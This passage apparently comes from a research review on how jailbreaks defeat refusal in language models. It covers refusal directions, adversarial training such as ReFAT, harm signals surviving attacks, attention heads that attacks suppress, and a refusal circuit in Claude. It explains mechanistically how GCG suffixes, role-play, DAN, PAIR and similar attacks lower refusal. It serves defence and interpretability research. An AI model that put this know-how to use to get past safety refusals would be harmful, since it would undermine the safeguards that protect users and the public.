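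Some components write against refusal even without an attack. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* identifies two feed-forward blocks in Qwen3-4B that do so on ordinary harmful prompts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a small number of attention heads with the same effect in reasoning models. Adversarial text could cancel refusal by making such components more active, but these studies did not measure whether a suffix does so. For GCG suffixes, diversion is better supported because the heads that promote refusal write less and attend less to the request. Cancellation could also contribute to the loss of refusal.

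### Training a model to refuse without the feature

If attacks work by lowering the refusal readout, developers could train a model to refuse harmful requests even when the readout is missing. Yu and colleagues did this with a method they call refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). During fine-tuning, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations on a random share of harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. For harmless requests, they left the activations unchanged and trained it to answer helpfully. Because training changes the model, they recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

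ReFAT is meant to imitate an attack without the computation needed to search for one. It needs about 50 percent more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no additional backward passes. To justify this shortcut, the ReFAT paper compares the refusal direction with 99 random directions of equal length. The versions of the refusal direction from the last few layers were close to the most damaging. This is a weak test of the worst case, because random directions in thousands of dimensions barely overlap with the refusal direction. The attack results are more persuasive. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three automated judges, when the model faced GCG suffixes or direct removal of the refusal feature.

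| Model | Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GCG suffixes | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Feature removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GCG suffixes | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Feature removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | GCG suffixes | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Feature removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

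Ordinary refusal training used the same harmful requests but left the feature in place, and it gave little protection against suffixes. The benefit of ReFAT must therefore come mostly from removing the feature during training. ReFAT barely changed general ability, with Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling from 65.9 to 65.2. But the share of harmless, risky-sounding questions that Mistral answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 percent.

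ReFAT trains models to resist removal of the refusal feature, and it did this clearly better than rival defences. Its lead was smaller against suffixes, and on Llama it did worse than two methods that perturb the model more generally, one of which cut suffix success to 9.1 percent. Suffixes therefore probably do more than weaken this one feature. Some suffixes that still worked against ReFAT had made the model switch to Italian or slang, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the instructions they used to compute the feature were too uniform to cover such cases.

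It is also uncertain how well the results replicate. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and its published figures could not be reliably reproduced. They instead tested a successor, DeepRefusal, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduced. DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and trains the model to recover after a harmful opening. Across five models and six attacks, 3.3 percent of attempts against it succeeded.

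Coalson and Hong's own method achieved 1.6 percent. It finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, trains the model to refuse without it and then finds the next one. Each round also removes all the earlier directions, so the model can't fall back on them. After ten rounds, Llama 3 8B still answered only 1 percent of harmful requests when all ten directions were removed at once. For a version trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the figure to 97 percent. Several refusal directions are evidently not enough if they depend on one another.

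Jailbreaks still weakened the new directions, but by different amounts. GCG suffixes lowered the cosine for each of the first five by 10 to 15 percent. Two other attacks lowered it by more than half for the first two directions and by less for the next three. The last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that no single direction captures. In a model like this, a low readout along the known directions would not mean that refusal had failed.

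## Whether harm is still recognised when the model complies

A low refusal readout can mean that the model missed the harm, or that it recognised the harm and complied anyway. Researchers who measured the harm signal during successful jailbreaks have reached opposite conclusions.

### Conflicting findings

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, concluded that effective jailbreaks weaken a model's representation of a prompt as harmful. They had ChatGPT rewrite 352 harmful questions as harmless ones with mostly the same words. They then computed a harmfulness vector as the average difference between the model's activations on the two sets of questions, taken at the end of the instruction. In most of their models, activations on successful jailbreaks had a clearly lower cosine similarity to this vector than activations on the same questions without a jailbreak.

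However, a larger drop didn't mean a more effective jailbreak. Of the two types with the largest drops, "distractors" worked on 79 percent of requests in Vicuna 13B and "poems" on 33 percent. A role-play prompt called AIM worked on 97 percent.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether losing the harm signal helps cause the jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it makes to the model's activations. Subtracting this average, the jailbreak vector, stopped most attacks that had succeeded, including attacks of other types. They then repeated the test after removing the harmfulness component from each vector. In Vicuna 13B, 2 percent of attacks still succeeded with the full vectors subtracted, 48 percent with the reduced vectors and 66 percent with random ones. Most of the benefit in that model therefore came from restoring the harm signal. In MPT 7B, the figures were 5,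 7 and 71 percent, so restoring the harm signal accounted for almost none of the benefit.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *JBShield* that models still recognise the harm in jailbreak prompts. They subtracted the last-token activations on benign prompts from those on harmful prompts and found the single direction that accounts for most of the differences, which they call the toxic concept. They used the same method to extract a second toxic concept from jailbreak prompts, and a "jailbreak concept" from the differences between jailbreak and plain harmful prompts.

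Zhang and colleagues interpreted the directions for the toxic and jailbreak concepts by listing the words each direction promotes most strongly. In Mistral 7B, the toxic direction promoted words such as "caution" and "warning", both for plain harmful prompts and for prompts with GCG suffixes. The jailbreak direction often promoted "sure" or "yes". They infer that the jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one, which would be a case of overshadowing.

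The word lists support this better for some attacks than others, since "caution" appears for only four of the nine. For requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, the first word listed is "decode". A direction that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts can reflect any difference between them, including their format.

In another experiment, they replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a benign one. Their detector still found the toxic concept in 692 of the edited prompts in Mistral 7B and 686 in Vicuna 13B, but in only 23 to 79 in the other three models. In those first two models, the toxic readout evidently responds to the role-play itself, so a high readout on a real jailbreak is weak evidence that the model recognised the harm.

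Zhang and colleagues also built a defence that strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept. It cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent. Weakening the jailbreak concept alone cut it to 12 percent, as expected if the jailbreak concept overshadows the toxic one. But the jailbreak concept is a difference between jailbreak and harmful prompts, much like the jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues. If a jailbreak weakens the harm signal, this difference includes the loss, so subtracting it restores the signal. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the toxic direction from the jailbreak concept first.

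### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal, which could reconcile the two findings. They examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, without jailbreaks. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled other accepted requests. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

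Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question. The harmfulness direction must do more than this, because it changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly".

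This test exposes a weakness in the study by Ball and colleagues. They validated their harmfulness vector by showing that it makes models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. Because the tokens at the end of an instruction may encode refusal, they repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over the whole instruction. The harm signal still dropped, though by less than before in every model except MPT 7B.

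Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produced a low refusal signal overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some types. For prompts whose persuasive wording got past Qwen2's refusals, a detector built from the harm signal classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for the guard model Llama Guard 3. In these cases, the model complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

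Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the harm and refusal signals among individual features. From the features most aligned with the refusal direction, they selected those with the largest estimated effect on refusal in each of seven categories of harm. They classed the features selected in all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma 2 2B and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B) and the other selected features as harm features.

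They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features by multiplying the harm features' activations by −3. The refusal features' activations fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features lowered the refusal features' activations by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. Changing the harm features also reduced the probability that the answer would start with "I", as refusals usually do, much more than changing the random features did.

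Yeo and colleagues studied the effect of jailbreaks using harmful requests phrased to look harmless, which GPT-4o rewrote to make the harm explicit. They kept only the requests whose explicit version was refused by the model being studied. The table shows how much weaker the features were for the disguised versions.

| Model | Outcome of the jailbreak | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
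|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Failed | 10% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks left the harm features almost intact in Llama, similar to the finding in *JBShield*, but halved them in Gemma, similar to the finding of Ball and colleagues. Both tests used the same source of requests and the same measure, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves, although the autoencoders used to find the features also differed. Failed jailbreaks also reduced Gemma's harm signal by 30 percent, so a model can lose that much of the signal and still refuse.

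The two sets may not fully separate harm from refusal. This method would count a general feature for danger as a refusal feature, because it would respond to all seven categories. Some of the 40 percent drop in Llama's refusal features could therefore be a loss of harm recognition.

In the same study, suffixes containing words such as "fictional" lowered the refusal features by 72 percent in Gemma but by 35 percent in Llama. In one Gemma example, the refusal features dropped sharply at that word, and also suppressing the harm features then had much less additional effect. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the suffix and the harm features act on refusal in similar ways. The pattern could also be a floor effect, since features already close to zero cannot fall much further.

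### Whether the measurements explain the disagreement

The four studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | Models | Jailbreaks | Token position | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B, three Llama models | 26 types, mostly handwritten, plus suffixes | End of the instruction; also an average over the instruction | Change in cosine from the plain harmful request |
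| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Nine attacks, including suffixes, role-play, rewriting, translation and encoding | Last token of the prompt | Similarity to the toxic concept, compared with a threshold |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2, Llama 2, Llama 3 | Suffixes, persuasion, prompt templates | Last instruction token for harm, last template token for refusal | Closeness to groups of harmful and harmless requests |
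| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Disguised requests, suffixes | Tokens of the prompt, including the final template tokens | Relative drop in selected features |

The best test of token position comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, because they read the same prompts in two places. They placed harmful requests inside four role-play scenarios, such as a military intelligence exercise, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without role-play, and let d be the same difference with it. They measured

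retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the difference d keeps its full strength along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. The harmful and harmless prompts share the same scenario, so much of the scenario's general effect drops out of d. Unlike a cosine, the score doesn't fall merely because the rest of the activation grows.

In three models, when role-play overcame refusal, retention of the harm signal in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, retention at the opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Whether the harm signal appears to survive therefore depends on which tokens are measured.

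Some of this difference is likely in a transformer, because role-play instructions that follow the request can't affect the activations at the request. A strong harm signal there shows that the model detected the harm before the rest of the prompt had any influence. The loss of signal at the opening tokens matters for behaviour, since adding back what was missing restored refusal. The best settings restored it for every prompt, but Chowdhury and colleagues chose those settings on the same prompts they used to measure the effect.

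Position may also explain why "distractors" and "poems" produced the largest drops without being the most effective jailbreaks. Both put the harmful question in the middle of several tasks. In Ball and colleagues' examples, the last task is a recipe for chocolate chip cookies or a haiku about Kant. A reading at the end may reflect that last task, even if the model recognised the harm earlier. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a related problem. Its harm readings depended partly on which token ended the instruction, so they were a poor comparison for refusal readings.

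The choice of baseline explains the result in *JBShield* better than token position does. Zhang and colleagues also read the end of the prompt, where the harm signal should be weakest, and still found it active. Suppose the harm readout averages 10 on plain harmful requests and 0 on benign ones, and a jailbreak lowers it to 6. The jailbreak has removed 40 percent of the signal relative to plain harmful requests, but the signal still counts as active if the threshold is 4. Both descriptions are correct, and neither shows whether a readout of 6 is enough to make the model refuse.

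The type of attack matters too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found three different patterns when jailbreaks succeeded:

- DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, lowered the harm signal and raised the refusal signal.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both.

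An average over many attacks can therefore combine opposite effects. The PAIR result also shows that a high refusal readout does not guarantee refusal.

Attack type doesn't explain everything either, because Ball and colleagues found a weaker harm signal for persona prompts as well. They may have measured some of the refusal signal along with it, because they read the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal by layer 27. Harm may also be too varied for one vector to capture, since Zhao and colleagues found that its direction differs more between risk categories than the refusal direction does.

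Models can also recognise harm after they have started to comply. When Chua and colleagues read the activations during the answer, DAN and PAIR produced harm signals close to those of ordinary harmful answers. CodeAttack produced a weaker signal that was still distinguishable from that of benign answers. A monitor that reads activations during the answer could therefore catch some attacks that looked harmless in the prompt.

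Recognising the harm may not be enough to stop the model from complying. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Under these attacks, adding the harm direction back did not selectively restore refusal at any of the four layers or three strengths tested.

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks often weaken the harm signal at the end of the prompt, but not to the level of a benign request. When the request remains readable, the signal at the request itself can survive almost intact. This doesn't show that the refusal feature is overshadowed, because that feature would have to keep its strength while the model complied. In the role-play experiments, the harm signal survived in one place while the signal associated with refusal was weak in another. This could be explained by diversion, if the final tokens no longer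 receive information from the request, or by cancellation at those tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

### Dormant refusal features

A model may still refuse after a jailbreak weakens one refusal feature, if other features can replace it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such redundancy in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features that, when switched off, made the models comply with plain harmful requests. They did not use jailbreak prompts.

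Their search found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, but 77 of those in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Switching off an inactive feature should have no effect. Yet switching off all the features led to about 600 successful jailbreaks in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, out of 861 requests, while switching off only the active ones led to 372 and 103. The researchers conclude that the inactive features become active when the others are switched off, and then help to restore refusal.

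This would make it harder to cancel a single feature. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal readout exceeds 5. Feature A normally contributes 8, and feature B contributes 6 only when A is missing. If added context offsets all of A's contribution, later layers receive the same total as if A had never been active. B then activates, the readout rises to 6, and the model still refuses. Diversion would also trigger B, as long as B's evidence of harm comes from somewhere else. Overshadowing would not, because A stays at full strength and B therefore stays inactive.

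Redundancy offers less protection if the features share a direction. Prakash and colleagues began their search with features aligned with the refusal direction, so one large enough opposing contribution in a later layer could offset many of them at once. This would also fit the earlier finding that removing a single direction throughout the model stops it from refusing.

It is also unclear how many of the dormant features are backups for detecting harm. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on special tokens, almost always the one that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request and can't receive information from it, so features that activate there can't be responding to harm in the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own analysis, partly for that reason.

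The evidence is better in Gemma, where the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them on harmless prompts made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful, and strengthening them further made it refuse to discuss the subject. The number of backup features remains uncertain because autoencoders trained from different starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

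Prakash and colleagues leave the effect of jailbreak prompts to future work. An adversarial prompt might activate the dormant features, suppress them too, or remove the evidence that would activate them. To find out, researchers would have to track both the features that are active on the plain request and those that are not. If they tracked only the active ones, they could see a refusal feature disappear and miss the backup that replaces it.

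## Attention heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Among the components that write a refusal feature, attention heads are the easiest to examine one at a time, and some matter far more than others. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that removing a single head from Llama 2 7B raised its average compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 64 percent. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) likewise found that disabling a small subset of heads could bypass a model's safety training. Both results come from disabling heads directly, so they don't show how an attack affects a head that is still in place.

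In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared the activity of individual attention heads on plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of the same requests. They argue that attacks suppress some heads while others stay active, so the model complies but keeps an internal signal that the request is harmful.

### Tracing refusal back to single heads

Yin and colleagues started from the refusal direction r in a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Llama 2 7B). Let o be a head's weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, and let W_O be the matrix that converts o into the head's output to the residual stream. The head's contribution to the refusal readout is

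r · (W_O o) = (W_Oᵀ r) · o

so W_Oᵀ r is the refusal direction in the head's own coordinates. A head's score is the projection of o onto this vector at the end of the prompt.

To reach earlier layers, they also traced the refusal direction r back through each head's value matrix W_V, which turns the residual stream into value vectors. The result, W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r, is the direction in the head's input that raises its score. They summed these directions over all the heads in a layer, used the sum as the refusal direction for the layer below, and repeated the procedure down to layer 0.

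The result becomes less reliable with each step. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure ignores feed-forward blocks and normalisation. It also follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer, so it misses the output of early heads that reaches the middle layers directly through the residual stream. In Llama 3, a layer 0 head's score reflects only routes through heads in all of the next twelve layers. A drop in that score therefore doesn't prove that the head contributed less to the refusal readout in layer 12.

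### Sorting heads by overlap

Each comparison paired a harmful request that the model refused with a jailbreak version that it answered. Yin and colleagues began with about 10,000 attack samples from methods such as GCG, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. These yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset served as the harmless baseline.

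For each head, they estimated how its scores were distributed on harmless, harmful and attack prompts. They then compared two distributions p₁ and p₂ at a time using the overlap coefficient:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap between two score distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. The first step selects heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.5. The second step keeps only those whose scores on harmful and attack prompts also overlap by less than 0.5. Each remaining head is called an Adversarially Compromised Head if the attack lowered its average score, or a Safety-Aligned Head if the attack raised it. "Suppressed" and "strengthened" are safer names because they don't imply what the heads are for.

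| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads analysed | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Sensitive to harm, stable under attack | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed by attacks | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Strengthened by attacks | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60 percent of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The pattern is similar in Llama 3 70B, although 40 pairs are too few for precise estimates.

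The numbers of suppressed and strengthened heads depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3 8B, a threshold of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 45 suppressed and 51 strengthened. The two groups are similar in size at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. This could mean that attacks act on two specialised kinds of head, but a large change in wording might also raise some heads' scores and lower others in roughly equal numbers.

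A head can also count as "stable" when its average score falls by more than a standard deviation under attack, because two bell curves of equal width still overlap by 0.5 when their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The method does not require a head to score higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so a head whose score drops on harmful requests and returns to normal under attack counts as strengthened.

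### Whether suppressing the heads causes compliance

Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by pushing their outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about 0 percent to 95.0 percent in Llama 3 8B and 81.6 percent in Llama 2 7B with eight heads altered. Altering all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5 and 83.7 percent, while altering the same number of random heads produced only 4.0 and 10.2 percent. In Llama 3 70B, compliance rose from about 6 percent to 97 percent with 40 heads altered.

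A small group of heads can therefore switch off refusal in these models. Yin and colleagues describe this as one sufficient way to do so and don't claim that real attacks rely on it alone. The size of the effect may also be misleading, because they chose the strength of the intervention rather than copying the heads' outputs during an attack.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested three heads in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. At the tokens that open the answer, they replaced the heads' outputs with those the same heads produced when the prompt included a role-play scenario. Harmful compliance rose by only 20.5 percentage points.

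The suppressed heads' location in the first few layers suggests another explanation. Heads there help the model work out what the words mean, so disturbing them could stop it from recognising the harm at all. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that in Phi-3-medium, the first layer was the only one where removing attention clearly reduced refusal, and attributes this to general early processing rather than a refusal circuit. A comparison with random heads controls for damage to this processing only if the random heads come from the same layers, and Yin and colleagues don't say that theirs did.

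The altered models' answers stayed coherent in Yin and colleagues' printed examples. But when one request asked about evading a laboratory's screening tools, the altered model offered a guide to using them. That looks more like a misread request than a bypassed refusal. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by altering the early heads and checking whether the middle layers still represent the request as harmful.

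Yin and colleagues did not restore these heads during an attack, which would be necessary to learn whether real attacks depend on suppressing them. Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025) built a defence on a similar idea in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*. They compared refused prompts with successful attack versions and moved the influential heads' activations between the refusal and successful-attack states.

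In a restoration test, Chowdhury and colleagues also kept the role-play scenario in the prompt but gave the three heads in layer 15 the outputs they produce without it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points, while restoring random groups of heads in the same layer did not have this effect. At least one kind of attack therefore depends on a few heads. These are not the early heads that Yin and colleagues identified, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not search the first ten layers. Restoring a feed-forward block in layer 10 could also reduce compliance by 33.3 points, so an analysis limited to attention heads misses part of the mechanism.

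Other heads may promote compliance without writing anything along the refusal direction. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies "continuation heads" in Llama 2 7B, which favour continuing the text. Removing one in layer 13 made attacks less successful. If such a head outweighs an intact refusal signal, the failure is overshadowing, and sorting heads by their refusal scores would not reveal it.

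### Signed contributions from tokens

Yin and colleagues next asked which tokens suppress or strengthen the heads. They defined the contribution of token k to a head's standardised score as

z_k = a_k × (v_k · r_h − μ) / σ

Here a_k is the attention weight on the token, v_k is its value vector, and r_h is the refusal direction in the head's coordinates. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on harmless prompts. The attention weights sum to one, so the contributions add up exactly to the head's standardised score. Researchers can total them separately for the harmful request and the attack template around it.

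The request contributed almost nothing to either group of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The template contributed about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads and about +1.5 to the strengthened ones. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were about −4 and +2.

These contributions come close to direct evidence of cancellation because they have a sign, and the sign is negative for the attacker's text. Attention weights alone show only where a head reads from. If zero meant that a token had no effect on refusal, a contribution of −1.5 would show that the template worked against refusal.

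However, zero in this formula is the head's average score on harmless prompts. Suppose that average is 2, with a standard deviation of 1. During an attack, the template receives 90 percent of the head's attention, and the template's value vectors have an average projection of 0.4 onto the refusal direction. The template's standardised contribution is 0.9 × (0.4 − 2) = −1.44, but its raw contribution is 0.9 × 0.4 = +0.36. The template still adds slightly to refusal, and the score is low because attention has shifted to the template from text that would have added more. If the harmless mean were 0 and the average projection −1.6, the standardised contribution would still be −1.44, but the template would oppose refusal.

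One example in the appendix suggests real opposition. Scores for a suppressed head in layer 0 of Llama 2 peak at about 0.3 on harmful requests and about −0.2 under attack. The method uses raw scores at this stage, so this head does seem to reverse sign. Reporting μ for every suppressed head, or the contributions before subtracting μ, would show how common this is.

The request's near-zero contribution suggests that diversion also plays a part, because a token that receives very little attention contributes almost nothing, whatever it means. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar effect with GCG suffixes in Gemma 2 2B, where the harmful instruction's contribution to the final token almost disappeared from the early layers onward. A suppressed head could therefore lose the evidence of harm through diversion and then receive an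 opposing contribution from the template.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also provide a formula that avoids the problem with the zero point. If Y_T is everything that a group of tokens T adds to the final token through attention in one layer, its contribution along any direction v is

D_T(v) = (Y_T · v) / (v · v)

They set v to the layer's total attention output, which measures how much the suffix dominates. If v were the refusal direction instead, a negative value would mean that the suffix's own contribution opposes that direction, regardless of how the model responds to harmless prompts.

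### How robust the remaining signal is

Yin and colleagues call the activity that survives an attack "Robust Harmful Features", though it is clearly weaker than without the attack. In Llama 2, the average absolute activation of heads in the middle layers fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, a drop of 44 percent. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062, or 28 percent. Yin and colleagues give no figure for harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the remaining activity is related to harm.

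Using absolute values is also a problem, because a head at −0.2 counts the same as one at +0.2. If an attack made half the heads switch from promoting refusal to opposing it, this measure might not change.

The strengthened heads account for only a small part of the surviving activity. Suppressing them during attacks reduced that activity by another 18 percent in Llama 2 and 14 percent in Llama 3 8B. Yin and colleagues report no comparison with random heads for this test, so some of the reduction may have occurred whichever heads were suppressed.

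It is also doubtful that the strengthened heads detect harm. Their extra activity under attack comes almost entirely from the template, not the request, so they may be responding to personas, strange strings or demands to ignore rules. But earlier layers may have copied information about the request into template tokens that follow it, so the heads could still be responding to the request.

Putting harmless requests into the same attack templates, as Zhang and colleagues did for their toxic concept, would test whether the strengthened heads respond to harm. Their activity would be a signal of harm only if it dropped for the harmless requests. Yin and colleagues do not report this control for the heads in their main text or appendices. Their appendices trace one role-play request for a copyrighted film script, in which words such as "script" and "movie" raise the harm score in all three models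 shown. Without a harmless request about the same film for comparison, this could be a response to the topic.

Other researchers have used harmless requests as a control, with mixed results. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. They put harmless prompts that sound harmful into jailbreak templates, and a detector trained on plain prompts flagged 78 percent of them. When they retrained the detector with such prompts included as harmless examples, it flagged none of them and still flagged every harmful prompt, with or without a template. The first detector was evidently reacting to the template, but the model also contained a signal specific to harm that a detector could learn.

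Some attacks do suppress such a signal. In RWKV-6, another recurrent model, Bosco and Srinivasan found that their detector flagged 100 percent of harmful prompts without a persona template and none with one. A detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B and adapted to RWKV-6 also missed the prompts that used the template.

The matched role-play prompts of Chowdhury and colleagues provide a similar control in transformers. When role-play overcame refusal, the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the tokens of the request but mostly disappeared at the tokens that open the answer. On one standard set of requests, the difference at those opening tokens shrank to between 17 and 29 percent of its usual size in three models. Yin and colleagues also measured activity near the end of the prompt. If their attacks behave like these role-play prompts, much of the activity they found there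 would also appear with harmless requests.

### Reading the signal with a detector

Yin and colleagues built a detector to show that the surviving signal is useful. It projects the heads' outputs onto the refusal direction and standardises them against harmless prompts. It then keeps the components that best separate harmful from harmless prompts and averages the highest scores. They tested it on ten public datasets using macro-F1, which averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts and penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The table compares the detector with counting each model's refusals as detections.

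| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |

With Llama 3 8B, the detector slightly outperformed the guard models WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877) and did much better than Llama Guard 4 (0.666). The largest gains were on attacks. On SALAD-Bench, a large collection of attack prompts, Gemma's own refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. The models' activations contain information that their refusals do not reflect.

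These scores don't show that the strengthened heads supply this information, because the Llama 3 version averages 875 components and there are only 17 strengthened heads. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't train a classifier, but they used labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold.

The attack datasets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but Yin and colleagues don't say whether the harmless ones also use attack templates. If they don't, a detector could score well by recognising the templates. The closest test in the appendices uses harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake, but these prompts don't use attack templates. The Llama 3 detector wrongly flagged 58 percent of them, while the model itself refused 67 percent.

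## Features that inhibit or compete with one another inside Claude

Under the suppression hypothesis, ordinary features, such as those for fiction, can switch off a safety feature. This is more plausible if features already inhibit one another when nobody is attacking the model. Researchers at Anthropic have traced one case of such inhibition in Claude, and it controls a kind of refusal.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

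In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward blocks, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the others on a particular prompt.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no record of such a person. In the graph, this reply comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When asked about Michael Jordan, Claude answers "Basketball", and features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features.

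Contributions to a feature's input can cancel each other. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature activates when its input exceeds 2, and that the chat format always contributes 6. If a familiar name subtracts 5, the input is 1 and the feature stays off, even though the chat format still contributes 6.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in both directions. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make it refuse. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the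 mechanism.

The circuit can fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Apparently the name was familiar enough to hold back the refusal, even though Claude had not learned any of his papers. Strongly inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active, and Claude eventually declined to answer.

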